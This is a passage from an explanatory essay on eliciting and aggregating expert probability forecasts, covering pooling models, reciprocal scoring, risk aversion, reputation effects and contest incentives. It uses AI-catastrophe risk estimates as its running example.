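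| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| First medians | 0.10% | 25% |
| Actual final medians | 0.12% | 20% |
| Distance-weighted updating, run to the end | 12.6% | 12.6% |
| Distance-weighted updating, epsilon 0.01, three rounds | 2.9% | 22.2% |
| Bounded confidence, threshold of 20 points | 0.10% | 25% |
| Friedkin–Johnsen, λ = 0.11 | 2.6% | 22.5% |
| Friedkin–Johnsen in log-odds, λ = 0.042 | 0.13% | 21% |

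Distance-weighted updating does worst when run to the end. Stopping it after three rounds gives about the right gap between the two sides, but multiplies the sceptics' estimate by almost 30, because two experts always move by the same number of percentage points. The Friedkin–Johnsen model fails in the same way if both sides have the same λ and the calculation uses percentages. If the calculation uses log-odds instead, the Friedkin–Johnsen model comes close to both medians with the same weight of about 4% for both sides.

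That fit is weak evidence for the Friedkin–Johnsen model, because one before-and-after comparison provides only two numbers, and a single weight could have matched both by luck. A log-odds version of distance-weighted updating would match them just as well if the organiser stopped it at the right moment. If updating continued, the Friedkin–Johnsen groups would stay at about 0.13% and 21%, while the distance-weighted groups would keep moving until they met at 1.8%.

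McCluskey recalls that discussions petered out after a couple of weeks. This favours a model in which forecasters stop changing their views, but it is one person's impression of a different project.

The 4% also doesn't measure well how much the two sides influenced each other, because three of the six concerned participants who moved said they were responding to political news. Without that news, the best value of λ might have been even lower.

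Bounded confidence explains why the two groups barely moved each other, but it explains the disagreement within each group less well. The sceptics' first answers all lay between almost zero and 3%. With any threshold of three percentage points or more, every sceptic would have listened to every other, and their answers should have merged or nearly merged. Eight weeks later, their answers still ranged from 0.0001% to 2%, a 20,000-fold difference. The two groups' final medians differed by a factor of only about 170, so on a log-odds scale some sceptics were further from each other than the typical sceptic was from the typical concerned participant.

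The word "ignore" is misleading here too. The participants listened to their opponents' arguments for weeks and could repeat them, but gave them little weight.

Forecasters may be influenced more by whom they trust than by how close another person's opinion is to their own. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because participants would take such a change as a sign of surprising new information, though it could also reflect deference. The Friedkin–Johnsen model can represent trust by giving trusted peers more weight however distant their opinions are, which distance-weighted updating can't do because it calculates every weight from the opinions alone.

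Applying the method to all 22 answers instead of the two medians would probably favour the sceptics. Their first answers were within three percentage points of each other, while the concerned participants' ranged from 4% to 65%. Tightly clustered answers stay close to where they started, and scattered ones move towards them, so the consensus would probably fall well below the 14.5% mean of the first answers. The concerned participants would lose influence because they disagreed about the size of the danger, even though all of them rated it higher than any sceptic did.

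None of the three rules can explain the longitudinal panel's results without an extra term for news. An organiser could add one by letting everyone's first opinion shift as evidence arrives. With λ at about 0.36, the Friedkin–Johnsen model would halve the gap between experts and superforecasters, and a shared rise of about 0.3 levels would then give the spring 2026 averages. But a model with no mutual influence, in which the news moved superforecasters more, fits equally well. The institute could distinguish between the two models by showing a random half of the panel the earlier results before repeating a question.

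Even if one of these rules fit well, that wouldn't make it a sensible way to form beliefs. People may keep their first opinion because they have evidence they can't easily put into words, or because they dislike admitting a mistake, and the Friedkin–Johnsen formula is the same in both cases. The reason matters less to an organiser who wants to report what a panel believes. After eight weeks of argument, the typical sceptic still put the risk at 0.12% and the typical concerned participant at 20%, so a consensus of 12.6% would have misreported both.

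## Paying for forecasts that cannot be scored in time

A sceptic who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.12% and an opponent who puts it at 20% might both think harder if money depended on the answer. The quadratic score can't create that incentive for a question like whether humanity will be extinct by 2100, because nobody would be alive to pay or collect if the answer were yes.

### Payment only if humanity survives

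Suppose an expert believes the chance of extinction is p and reports q. If humanity survives, the quadratic score is

2(1 − q) − q² − (1 − q)² = 1 − 2q²

If humanity dies out, the expert gets nothing, whatever the report said. The expected payment is therefore

(1 − p)(1 − 2q²)

The expert's belief appears only in the first factor, which the report can't change. The second factor is largest when q is zero, so zero is the best report whether the expert believes 0.1% or 90%. Every other strictly proper score, including the logarithmic score, has the same fault, because each pays the most to a forecaster who ruled out an event that didn't happen.

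If the organiser pays $100 times the score, an expert who honestly reports 3% and survives earns 18 cents less than one who reports zero. An honest report of 25% costs $12.50, so the penalty falls mainly on the most worried experts. The expert at 3% has little reason to lie, but also earns nothing by working out whether the risk is 3% or 30%. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *the extinction tournament*, wonders whether superforecasters, who are used to contests, lean towards low answers for this reason.

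An organiser could pay part of the money in advance. If the expert receives 4q − 2q² today and a further 2 − 4q in 2100 if humanity survives, the best report is again p. But this works only for someone who values money in 2100 as much as money today. An expert who believes 3% and values a dollar in 2100 at 50 cents does best by reporting 51.5%, because a higher report brings more of the payment forward. To correct for this, the organiser would have to know how much each expert values money in 2100.

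### Disasters with survivors

A catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity would leave most forecasters or their heirs able to collect. The quadratic score then remains strictly proper, as long as they are equally likely to get their money whether or not the disaster happens. If they are only s times as likely to get it after a disaster, the best report is

q = sp / (sp + 1 − p)

For an expert who believes 12%, the best report is 10.9% when s is 0.9 and 6.4% when s is 0.5. If the catastrophe is extinction, s is zero.

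For survivable disasters, the bigger problem is the long wait for payment. If the organiser pays $100 times the score, an expert who believes the probability is 12% but reports 2.13%, the superforecasters' median in the 2022 tournament, earns on average $1.95 less than by reporting 12%. If the payment comes in 2100 and the expert discounts future money at 5% a year, that loss is worth about five cents today. Ezra Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that it is very hard to make people care about a $10 reward for being right about 2100.

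### How reciprocal scoring works

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed a way to pay forecasters within days, by comparing their answers with other people's instead of with the outcome. It has four steps:

1. The organiser recruits people with a record of accurate forecasts.
2. The organiser divides them at random into two teams that can't communicate with each other.
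3. Each forecaster submits an estimate, after discussing the question with teammates.
4. The organiser finds each team's median and pays every forecaster according to the squared distance between their estimate and the *other* team's median. A smaller distance earns more.

Suppose a forecaster reports f, and the other team's median, still unknown, is M. The forecaster's expected penalty is

expected squared distance = (f − expected M)² + variance of M

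Nothing the forecaster does can change the variance, so the best report is the expected value of M. The squared error that rewarded accuracy on a football game therefore now rewards expected agreement with the other team. The forecaster's own belief matters only if it helps predict that team's answer. Someone who believes 25% but expects the others to say 1% should report 1%. Someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that the others will say 1% and a 20% chance that they will say 6% should report 2%, which may be nobody's opinion.

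Carvalho and Larson needed an incentive for experts to move towards their colleagues' opinions, but under the ordinary quadratic score, experts expect to lose by doing so. Under reciprocal scoring, they expect to gain. But the experts furthest from the expected median have the most to gain, whereas in distance-weighted updating, experts give distant opinions the least weight.

Karger and colleagues trace the idea behind reciprocal scoring to John Maynard Keynes, who compared investing to a newspaper contest in which readers win by picking the faces that other readers will pick. What we can learn from such a contest depends on who the other readers are. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that a forecaster who had to predict a random New Yorker's answer to a complex question might just say 50%. Reciprocal scoring has forecasters predict the answers of accurate forecasters, in the hope that the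 best way to do this is to work out the truth.

### Anna, Bob and Charlie

Karger and colleagues give an example of how that hope can fail. Anna, Bob and Charlie must each estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each would say zero with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, and 500 million after serious modelling. They win a large prize if all three give the same answer and nothing if they don't.

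The game has three simple *equilibria*, outcomes in which nobody can gain by changing their answer alone. The players can all say zero, all say 100 million, or all say 500 million. If Bob and Charlie say zero, Anna would only lose the prize by reporting her careful model's answer. The organiser can't reject the lazy answers without already knowing that 500 million is the careful one, in which case they wouldn't need to ask.

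Karger and colleagues give conditions under which everyone on the panel gives the careful answer. Anna must always work hard, Bob and Charlie must know that somebody on the panel does, the prize must be large enough to make the effort worthwhile, and everyone must believe that anyone who works hard will arrive at the same answer. Bob and Charlie then have to do the work too, because it is the only way to match Anna's answer.

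The last condition is hard to meet for AI risk, because the participants in the 2023 project worked for weeks and still disagreed. If Bob knows that Anna is diligent but not which side she is on, he can't predict what she will say by working hard himself.

Karger and colleagues also list four ways in which forecasters might depart from honest effort, with safeguards against each.

| Problem | Safeguards |
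|---|---|
| A forecaster expects the other team to be biased and copies the bias | Recruit people with strong records |
| A forecaster ignores evidence that the other team may not have | Use large teams that share information freely |
| Forecasters are lazy | Require visible contributions to discussion, and give prizes for good explanations |
| Friends on different teams agree on their answers | Keep membership anonymous, watch how people reason, and use more than two teams |

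To show why large teams help, they suppose that each member of the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article. The chance that all 50 members miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so a forecaster who has read it should use it. With a team of twelve, the size in their own policy tournament, the chance that everyone misses it is 28%. And the other team's median will reflect the article only if whoever finds it persuades enough teammates.

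### A published figure can take over

Karger and colleagues back up the method with a model in which forecasters care about the truth as well as the prize. If α is the weight on the truth and π the weight on the prize, the best report is

f = (α × own best estimate + π × expected average of the others) / (α + π)

In the model, each forecaster starts with no idea which answers are more plausible and has only a private piece of evidence, which is right on average. Their best guess about the others' answers is therefore also their best guess about the truth, so they report it honestly. A bigger prize encourages them to gather better evidence.

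The result changes if everybody has seen the same published estimate. Suppose all the forecasters know of a survey that put the risk at 5%, and each gives it the same weight as their own evidence. One forecaster's evidence points to 25%, so her honest estimate is 15%. She expects the others' evidence to point to 15% on average. If they report honestly, she expects their reports to average 10%, halfway between 15% and the survey's 5%, so her best report is 10%.

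But the others can reason the same way. If she expects them to, her best report falls to 7.5%, then to 6.25%, and so on until everyone reports 5%. Forecasters who also care about the truth stop a little earlier. If the prize matters nine times as much to them as the truth does, she reports 6.8%.

In this example, the forecasters use the survey and ignore their own evidence because they can only count on others having the survey. Karger and colleagues cite a similar result from 2014 by Bo Waggoner and Yiling Chen, in which paying two people to agree gets them to report what they know in common. Experts on AI risk have read the same surveys and essays, so an organiser could end up paying them to agree too soon.

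### Two experiments

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested whether reciprocal scoring reduces accuracy. They recruited 1,284 people online and asked them ten questions that would resolve on 30 June, such as the price of oil, the temperature in Sydney and the number of new COVID-19 cases in India. They randomly assigned them to three groups. One group competed for accuracy under a Brier score, and another to match the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. In both, the best five forecasters won $100 each. In the control group, the prizes went to five people chosen at random.

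The table shows errors relative to the control group's average, in standard deviations, so lower figures are more accurate. The range column covers forecasts of five points in each person's range of likely values.

| Group | People | Median error, best guess | Median error, range | Median minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Brier score | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
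| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

Both groups with an incentive beat the control group. Their best guesses were about equally accurate, but the Brier group did slightly better on the full range. A difference that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. For questions like these, rewarding people for predicting what superforecasters will say seems to work almost as well as rewarding them for predicting the outcome.

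But the researchers scored the superforecasters in this experiment on the outcomes, so the superforecasters weren't predicting anyone else's answers. The instructions, however, told the reciprocal group that the superforecasters' scores would depend on matching one another. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) therefore classes the experiment as closer to *proxy scoring*, which pays people for matching a good outside estimate of the truth. The experiment didn't test the case where the lazy equilibria arise, in which two teams each try to guess what the other will say.

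Paying only the top five also makes the comparison harder to interpret. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) points out that proper scores encourage honesty when each forecaster is rewarded according to their own score, but that a single prize for the best forecaster distorts this incentive.

The other experiment did use two teams predicting each other. In August 2020, about a dozen accurate forecasters on each team spent two weeks estimating American deaths from COVID-19. They forecast deaths under current policy, under each of eleven new policies, such as a mask mandate, and under each of two combinations of policies.

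The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83 between their rankings for lives saved in 2020. Karger and colleagues take this as evidence that the method gives stable answers. But there was no unpaid group for comparison, and two teams that read the same epidemiological models might have agreed anyway. Some of the agreement also comes from the choice of policies, because anyone would expect a mask mandate plus a stay-at-home order to save more lives than either alone.

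The forecasters were much too optimistic about total deaths. Their median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, and just under 379,000 people died. For 2021 it was about 110,000, and almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September. The median forecaster had given only a 5% chance of more than 300,000 deaths in the whole year.

In an anonymous survey afterwards, seven of the 19 respondents admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, by an average of 15% by their own estimate. All seven had used their own team's median as a guide to the other team's, even if it might be wrong, and four had expected the other team to be biased. These were experienced forecasters, whose strong records were supposed to remove the temptation to misreport.

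Karger and colleagues see it as an advantage that the method can avoid answers with two separate peaks, which are hard to interpret. A policymaker may need a single peak when estimating deaths under a mask mandate. But when half a panel puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and the other half puts it at 20%, the organiser should report both peaks.

### What the 2022 tournament paid for

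Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, planned how to use reciprocal scoring for questions about extinction and similar risks. They proposed pairing every question that would take decades to resolve with one about what other forecasters would say, which the organiser could score almost at once. They called this *shadowing*. They described such measures as a "silver standard" and advised treating them with caution, as imperfect substitutes for accuracy.

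The tournament that began a few months later kept the questions separate. On long-run risks, participants gave three answers:

- their own forecast, with no payment for accuracy;
- a prediction of what the superforecasters would say, with a bonus for accuracy;
- a prediction of what the experts would say, also with a bonus.

For questions with earlier deadlines, the organisers set aside money for bonuses in 2024 and 2030 under a proper scoring rule. The well-known estimates of extinction risk come from the unpaid answers, so nobody could earn or lose a bonus by giving 0.38% or 3% as their own forecast of extinction caused by AI.

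This design was sensible because paying people to bring their own forecasts close to a group's median would have turned those forecasts into guesses about the group. Asking for such guesses separately also let the organisers see who understood the other participants.

Forecasters who were good at predicting others' forecasts gave much lower estimates of risk. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (Clancy, 2023) reports estimates of the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100. The fifth of superforecasters who predicted others best put it at 0.4%, and the fifth who predicted worst put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. Clancy suggests that the best predictors plausibly understood their opponents' arguments best, which would be a reason to trust their lower estimates.

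A more mundane explanation is that people tend to assume others think as they do, which causes smaller errors for those whose own views are already close to the typical answer. The superforecasters' median for extinction from any cause was 1%. Suppose two experts, one at 32% and one at 1.1%, each guess that median by moving three-quarters of the way from their own view to 1%. The first guesses 8.75% and misses by almost eight points. The second guesses 1.03% and is almost exactly right, despite knowing no more about superforecasters than the first.

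Familiarity also affects how well people predict other people's forecasts. Superforecasters beat experts at this only because they were better at predicting fellow superforecasters, many of whom they may have known for years, so skill at this task is weak evidence about who is right.

### Why the bonuses did not bring agreement

The bonuses rewarded participants for predicting what each group would forecast, so participants could earn them without changing their minds. An expert who believed the risk of extinction was 20% could predict that the superforecasters would say 1% and the experts 6%, collect both bonuses, and still believe 20%.

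Scoring everyone's own forecast against a single target would have produced more agreement on paper. If that target had been the superforecasters' median, an expert who thought the risk was 6% would have gained by writing 1%. The gap between the groups might have almost disappeared without any expert becoming less worried, and a minister would have seen what looked like a consensus.

The bonuses could still have helped indirectly, because someone who studies an opponent's arguments in order to predict them may find them convincing. Few participants were convinced, and Karger and colleagues suggest this may be because the risk of embarrassing feedback on their accuracy had receded. If so, leaving answers about 2100 unpaid made persuasion less likely, because nothing in the tournament could embarrass a forecaster about them. But the organisers didn't vary the payments at random, so we can't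 tell whether larger or different ones would have changed anyone's mind.

### Other ways to pay

The safest alternative is to pay for questions that resolve soon and bear on the long-run risk. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend groups of early-warning signs that are each closely related to the distant outcome but not to one another. An organiser worried that AI will upend white-collar work by 2040, for example, would look for several separate signs of it in the next few years. The Forecasting Research Institute has also tested *conditional trees*, a method of generating such questions. Researchers interviewed 24 people, most of them experts, about which events would change their view of AI risk.

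A proper score works normally on these questions, but it can't be applied to estimates of how likely the sign is to lead to disaster. In the earlier example, an organiser could score Ann's and Bob's forecasts of whether AI will learn to evade shutdown by 2030, but their estimates of the risk of catastrophe if it does and if it doesn't would remain opinions. Most of the disagreement in the 2023 project seems to have been about estimates of that kind.

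*Bayesian truth serum*, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, tries to reward honest opinions. Each person answers a question and also predicts how everyone else will answer. Part of the reward is for accurate predictions. The rest goes to answers that are more common than people predicted, and is roughly

ln(actual share of the answer / predicted share of the answer)

Suppose 40% of a panel says that the risk of AI extinction is above 5%, but the panel predicted that only 25% would. Each of those people receives ln(0.40/0.25), or 0.47, while each member of the majority receives ln(0.60/0.75), or −0.22. This method can therefore reward a minority for reporting its view, which reciprocal scoring against a median would not do.

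It depends on people treating their own opinion as a sign that others share it, so that they expect it to be more common than the rest of the panel predicts. If everybody knows that the panel is split 40 to 60, neither answer is more common than predicted, and this part of the reward is zero. The theory also assumes a common prior, as does *choice-matching*, a related method that scores people partly on the predictions of those who gave the same answer. Both methods reward sincerity, so a panel could be honest and still be wrong.

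Other researchers have tried to score forecasts without knowing the outcome. *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* (2021) describes *surrogate scoring rules*, which aim to keep the useful properties of proper scores by using other people's reports as an unreliable version of the answer and correcting for the errors. The organiser estimates those errors from many similar questions, so the method suits a job like labelling thousands of images but not forecasting human extinction, for which no such set of questions exists.

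*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) proposes a market that stops at a random moment and pays most traders according to how close their predictions were to the final one. The last trader has seen everyone else's predictions, so in theory their prediction is a better guide to the truth than a randomly chosen trader's. But if traders interpret the same evidence differently, as the sceptics and the concerned participants did, the payments will depend on which kind of trader comes last.

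Experts sometimes can't agree on whether an event has happened, which could easily become a problem for questions about artificial general intelligence. *Proof of principle for a self-governing prediction and forecasting reward algorithm* (2023) deals with fields where this happens by combining a proper score with measures of the group's consensus and of each prediction's relevance. This is meant to encourage opponents to work together, but paying for consensus also gives them a reason to feign it.

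An organiser who wants to keep disagreement visible could instead pay people to predict each side separately. Karger and colleagues describe a project on China that identified four schools of thought and treated the ability to predict all four as a mark of a good forecaster. The 2022 tournament did something similar with its two groups. On an AI panel, a sceptic would earn the most by correctly stating what worried experts believe, and worried experts would earn the most by doing the same for sceptics. Each side's own forecasts would be unpaid and would stay as far apart as their beliefs.

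## Experts who do not maximise their expected score

Every payment scheme so far assumes that forecasters care only about maximising their expected payment. Carvalho and Larson assume the same when they justify their weights. They use "rational" to describe experts who maximise their expected score, and they take utility to be linear in that score. Each extra point is therefore worth as much as the last, so a sure 50 points is as good as an even chance of 100 points or nothing. These assumptions also exclude other motives, such as protecting a reputation or beating a rival.

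The proof that the experts end in agreement does not assume that they maximise their expected score, because it holds for any starting numbers, honest or not. That assumption matters only for the claim that experts prefer opinions close to their own, which is meant to justify the weights.

### Risk aversion

A risk-averse expert would rather have a sure $50 than an even chance of $100 or nothing. Suppose the organiser pays 1 − (1 − q)² if the event happens and 1 − q² if it doesn't, where q is the reported probability. This is the quadratic score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. An expert who believes p and gets utility u from money chooses q to maximise

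p × u(1 − (1 − q)²) + (1 − p) × u(1 − q²)

Armantier and Treich (2010), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, give the condition for the best report:

p(1 − q) × u′(1 − (1 − q)²) = (1 − p)q × u′(1 − q²)

Here u′ is the value to the expert of a little more money. Rearranging gives

reported odds = true odds × (value of an extra dollar if the event happens / value of an extra dollar if it doesn't)

If an expert's utility is linear, an extra dollar is always worth the same to them, and they do best by reporting the probability they believe. For a risk-averse expert, an extra dollar is worth more when the payment is small. If they think a catastrophe is unlikely and report that honestly, they will be paid little if it happens, so they insure themselves by reporting a higher probability than they believe.

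If utility is the square root of the payment, the condition becomes

true odds = (reported odds)^(3/2) × √((2 − q)/(1 + q))

An expert who believes 3% should then report about 7.5%. If the top payment is $100, the honest report pays $5.91 if the event happens and $99.91 if it doesn't, while a report of 7.5% pays $14.44 or $99.44. The expert gives up 47 cents in the likely case to gain $8.53 in the unlikely one. This costs 20 cents on average, but the payment varies less.

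The table applies the formula to four pairs of beliefs. The first two are the 2022 tournament's medians for extinction and catastrophe caused by AI, the third is the final medians from the 2023 project, and the fourth is from Carvalho and Larson's example. No organiser could pay on extinction, so the first row only illustrates the arithmetic.

| Beliefs | Reports | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
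| 0.38% and 3% | 1.9% and 7.5% | 2.6 becomes 5.6 | 7.9 becomes 3.9 |
| 2.13% and 12% | 6.0% and 18.7% | 9.9 becomes 12.7 | 5.6 becomes 3.1 |
| 0.12% and 20% | 0.9% and 26.3% | 19.9 becomes 25.4 | 167 becomes 29 |
| 5% and 90% | 10.5% and 83.4% | 85 becomes 73 | 18 becomes 8 |

Whether risk aversion narrows or widens the spread therefore depends on whether the spread is measured as a ratio or in percentage points. When both probabilities are small, the ratio between them shrinks to roughly its two-thirds power, so a factor of eight becomes four and a factor of a thousand would become a hundred. The gap in percentage points grows as long as both beliefs are below about 13%. It shrinks when the beliefs are far apart on either side of 50%, because the expert at 90% is insuring against the opposite outcome.

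Distance-weighted updating would merge the first pair of reports into 4.7%, although neither expert believes the risk is above 3%. These experts also don't always prefer opinions closer to their own. If the expert who believes the risk is 3% had to submit a colleague's forecast, they would choose 9% over 0.38%, even though 0.38% is less than half as far from their belief. They would also choose 9% over their own belief of 3%.

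### Small payments and other money

In the square-root example, the payment is all the money the expert has. Suppose the expert also has $100,000 in savings and thinks about their total wealth. A payment of up to $100 then hardly changes the value of an extra dollar, so the best report is 3.001%. This is the usual argument for keeping payments small.

Making the payments small works only if people think about their total wealth. Someone with a square-root utility for the payment alone would report 7.5% whether the top payment was one dollar or a million. Armantier and Treich show that the effect of payment size depends on *relative risk aversion*, which measures how strongly a person avoids gambling a given fraction of their income. If it rises with income, smaller payments bring reports closer to the truth. If it falls, smaller payments can push reports further away, at least until they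 become very small.

Small payments also don't help if the event itself would change the expert's wealth. Suppose a survivable AI catastrophe would halve the $100,000 in savings. With square-root utility, an extra dollar would then be worth 1.41 times as much after the catastrophe as without it, so an expert who believes 3% should report 4.2%, however small the payment. A colleague with the same savings who believes 0.38% should report 0.54%. The ratio between them hardly changes, but the gap grows from 2.6 to 3.7 percentage points. The loss of wealth pushes reports up, while doubt about collecting the money after a disaster pushes them down, so the organiser can't tell whether a given expert's report is too high or too low without knowing about both.

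A chance to bet on the event can produce false agreement. Suppose a prediction market sells shares for 5 cents that pay $1 if a catastrophe happens. An expert who thinks the shares are cheap can buy them, then report a lower probability so that the forecast pays more if the catastrophe doesn't happen and the shares become worthless. Armantier and Treich prove that anyone who bets some but not all of their stake should report exactly the probability implied by the price. If experts each have $100 to bet, can earn at most $100 for the forecast, and have utility equal to the square root of their total money, those who believe the probability is between about 3.8% and 19% should all report 5%, so a fivefold disagreement would be missing from the reports even before they were averaged.

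### What people do in the laboratory

Armantier and Treich tested these predictions on 301 current and former university students in Burkina Faso in 2009. The students bet on rolls of two ten-sided dice by choosing from a table of payments that followed the quadratic score. The researchers knew the true probabilities, which ran from 3% to 90%, so they could see how far each choice was from the honest one.

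On average, the students chose as if unlikely events were more likely than they were and likely events less likely. Multiplying the payments by ten increased the distortion. The top payment was then about $88, slightly more than a new graduate's average monthly salary. Students who received a fixed fee were closer to the truth on average, but their answers were noisier. Both results support the advice to keep payments small.

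Other predictions held only in part. Students who would receive a bonus if the event happened gave lower probabilities for likely events, as the theory predicts, but the bonus had no obvious effect on their probabilities for the least likely ones. Students who could bet on the event did so, and their reports became flatter but didn't all converge on a single number. The false agreement in the market example is therefore a limiting case, and real experts' reports would probably converge only partly.

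The distortion was also larger when the probabilities were harder to work out, for example when they depended on the sum of two dice. Simple risk aversion can't explain this difference, since the true probabilities and the payments were the same. An expert estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe faces a much harder problem than working out the odds for two dice.

A well-known remedy is to pay experts in lottery tickets. *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, by Hossain and Okui, turns the score into a chance of winning a fixed prize, and Sandroni and Shmaya apply the same principle to the Brier score. Since the expert either wins the prize or doesn't, with no payment in between, reporting their true belief is best whatever their attitude to risk. But the incentive is weak, since an expert who believes 3% has a 97.1% chance of winning after an honest report and a 96.9% chance after reporting 7.5%.

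Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, found that this remedy works poorly when people can see how it pays. They told students at the University of Pittsburgh the probability that a computer had chosen a red urn, for instance 80%, and asked them to report it back for a chance to win $8. The table shows the trade-off the students faced.

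| Report for red | Chance of winning if red | Chance of winning if blue | Overall chance when red is 80% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

When students saw these chances and the correct answer was not 50%, they gave a wrong answer 53% of the time, usually one closer to 50%. When the researchers told students only that honesty gave the best chance of winning, the figure was 20%. In another version, students learned the chances gradually from feedback, and wrong answers became more common as the session went on. One participant explained that answering 50% guaranteed a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn it was.

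The students' attitudes to risk, which the researchers measured separately, didn't predict who gave wrong answers. This was also true in their test of the ordinary quadratic score. So the square-root example may predict the direction correctly but give the wrong reason for it. Some students seem to have disliked uneven odds. Others struggled to combine two probabilities, since a calculator that did it for them reduced the errors. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* confirms the pull towards the centre, but it is a reanalysis of the original data, not a new experiment.

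The reason reports move towards 50% matters for small probabilities. In the urn experiments, reports for probabilities of 20% and 80% moved on average about 29% of the way to 50%. If forecasts of AI risk moved by the same fraction, beliefs of 0.38% and 3% would become roughly 15% and 17%, and the gap would shrink from 2.6 points to 1.9. Square-root utility would instead more than double the original gap. The students never had to repeat a probability below 20%. Some later questions, which asked them to update after seeing balls drawn from the urn, had correct answers below 20%, but wrong answers to those could also be calculation mistakes. The results therefore don't show which pattern would hold for a belief of 3%.

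In *A Truth Serum for Non-Bayesians*, Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues (2009) propose correcting experts' answers instead of the payment. The organiser first asks each expert about events with known probabilities, such as dice rolls, to measure how that expert's reports differ from them, then uses the result to correct the expert's other reports. If an expert reports 7.5% for a dice roll with a 3% probability, a report of 7.5% on AI would be corrected to 3%. The method doesn't require experts to follow standard utility theory, but it magnifies noise when probabilities are low. Under the square-root formula, a report of 1.9% is corrected to 0.38% and one of 2.5% to 0.57%, which increases the difference between them from about 30% to 50%.

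The cheapest remedy is to ask experts for their estimates without paying for the answers. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* describes an experiment by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon that compared elaborate payment rules with simply asking, and concludes that the rules' theoretical advantages don't always produce better data. The best-known estimates of AI extinction risk come from questions that carried no payment, so risk aversion over a score can't have distorted them. But those experts' supposed preference for nearby opinions can't rest on a score either, because they never received one.

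### Protecting a name or making one

Friedman observes that reputation can pull forecasts towards the consensus or away from it. Established experts lose little reputation by making a mistake that many others also made, so they have a reason to stay close to the consensus. Nobody will remember a newcomer for being the fifteenth person to say 5%, which gives newcomers a reason to forecast something different.

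Suppose one expert believes the probability is 2%, another believes it is 30%, and both expect the panel to settle near 5%. If they dislike standing out as much as they dislike misreporting, and both dislikes grow with the square of the distance, each reports the midpoint between their belief and 5%. They report 3.5% and 17.5%, which halves the gap from 28 points to 14. This agreement is premature because neither expert has learned anything. If both instead exaggerate their distance from 5% by a quarter, they report 1.25% and 36.25%, and the gap grows to 35 points.

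On a mixed panel, the two effects could cancel out and leave the spread looking normal even though no report was honest. To detect this, an organiser would have to compare the experts' public statements with their anonymous answers. The pressure may be stronger for AI catastrophe than in fields where forecasts soon resolve. Someone who gives an inflated or timid estimate for 2100 can keep a good reputation for an entire career, while a weather forecaster who exaggerates will lose credibility within weeks.

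Distance-weighted updating offers some protection, because the organiser can collect opinions privately, so experts never need to see one another's. But they can still guess the consensus from published surveys. If an expert reports that guess instead of their real belief, the weights will measure how close colleagues are to the expert's public position, and the real belief won't enter the calculation.

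### Prizes for the best forecaster

Forecasting contests usually reward only the top scores. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues show why this undermines a strictly proper score. In their example, one forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance and another believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first forecaster wins only if the event doesn't happen, giving them a 20% chance of winning by their own estimate. If they instead report more than 90%, they win if the event happens, which raises their chance to 80%.

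The same reasoning drives forecasts of rare disasters towards zero. Suppose two experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 3% and 0.38%, and only the expert with the better score wins a prize. If the first expert reports 3%, they win only if the catastrophe happens, which by their own estimate is a 3% chance. If they report 0.1% instead, their chance of winning rises to 97%. If the other expert expects this, they will go lower still, and the published forecasts will differ by only a fraction of a percentage point.

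A large contest can have the opposite effect. If 99 other people have all reported zero and the organiser breaks ties at random, an expert who also reports zero has a 1% chance of the prize. Any higher report gives a 3% chance, because the expert will win alone if the catastrophe happens. The expert therefore does better by reporting a different number from the others, which makes the reports look more divided than the beliefs.

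Lichtendahl and Winkler's *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (2007) found that forecasters who want to beat a rival should typically exaggerate towards zero or one. Some contestants do take their rivals into account. Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict American college basketball games, told the organisers that he had modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

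Carvalho and Larson's football data came from a contest of this type. They say its quadratic score "fits perfectly" with their theory, but only the contestants with the highest totals won prizes. The website advised everyone to report their true probabilities, and many probably did, since the contest was free and mostly for fun. But a contestant who wanted to finish first out of 519 had reason to take risks. Some of the extreme forecasts that the method discounted may have been tactical. If so, it was sensible to discount them, but that is not a reason to discount extreme forecasts from a panel of sincere experts.

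Witkowski and colleagues mention a model in which averaging exaggerated forecasts gives a more accurate group forecast than averaging honest ones, presumably because exaggeration offsets the average's tendency to stay too close to 50%. They add that better ways of combining honest forecasts usually beat simple averaging in practice.

They also prove that no contest that picks its winner by a fixed rule can give everyone a strict incentive to be honest. With a limited number of possible winners and an unlimited number of possible reports, some false report must do as well as the truth. Their solution is a lottery. With n forecasters and scores between 0 and 1, each one's chance of winning can be

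(1 + own score − average score of the others) / n

The experts' chances of winning the prize add up to 1, and because no expert can change the others' scores, each can improve their chance only by raising their own expected score. Risk aversion doesn't matter, since there is only one prize to win or lose.

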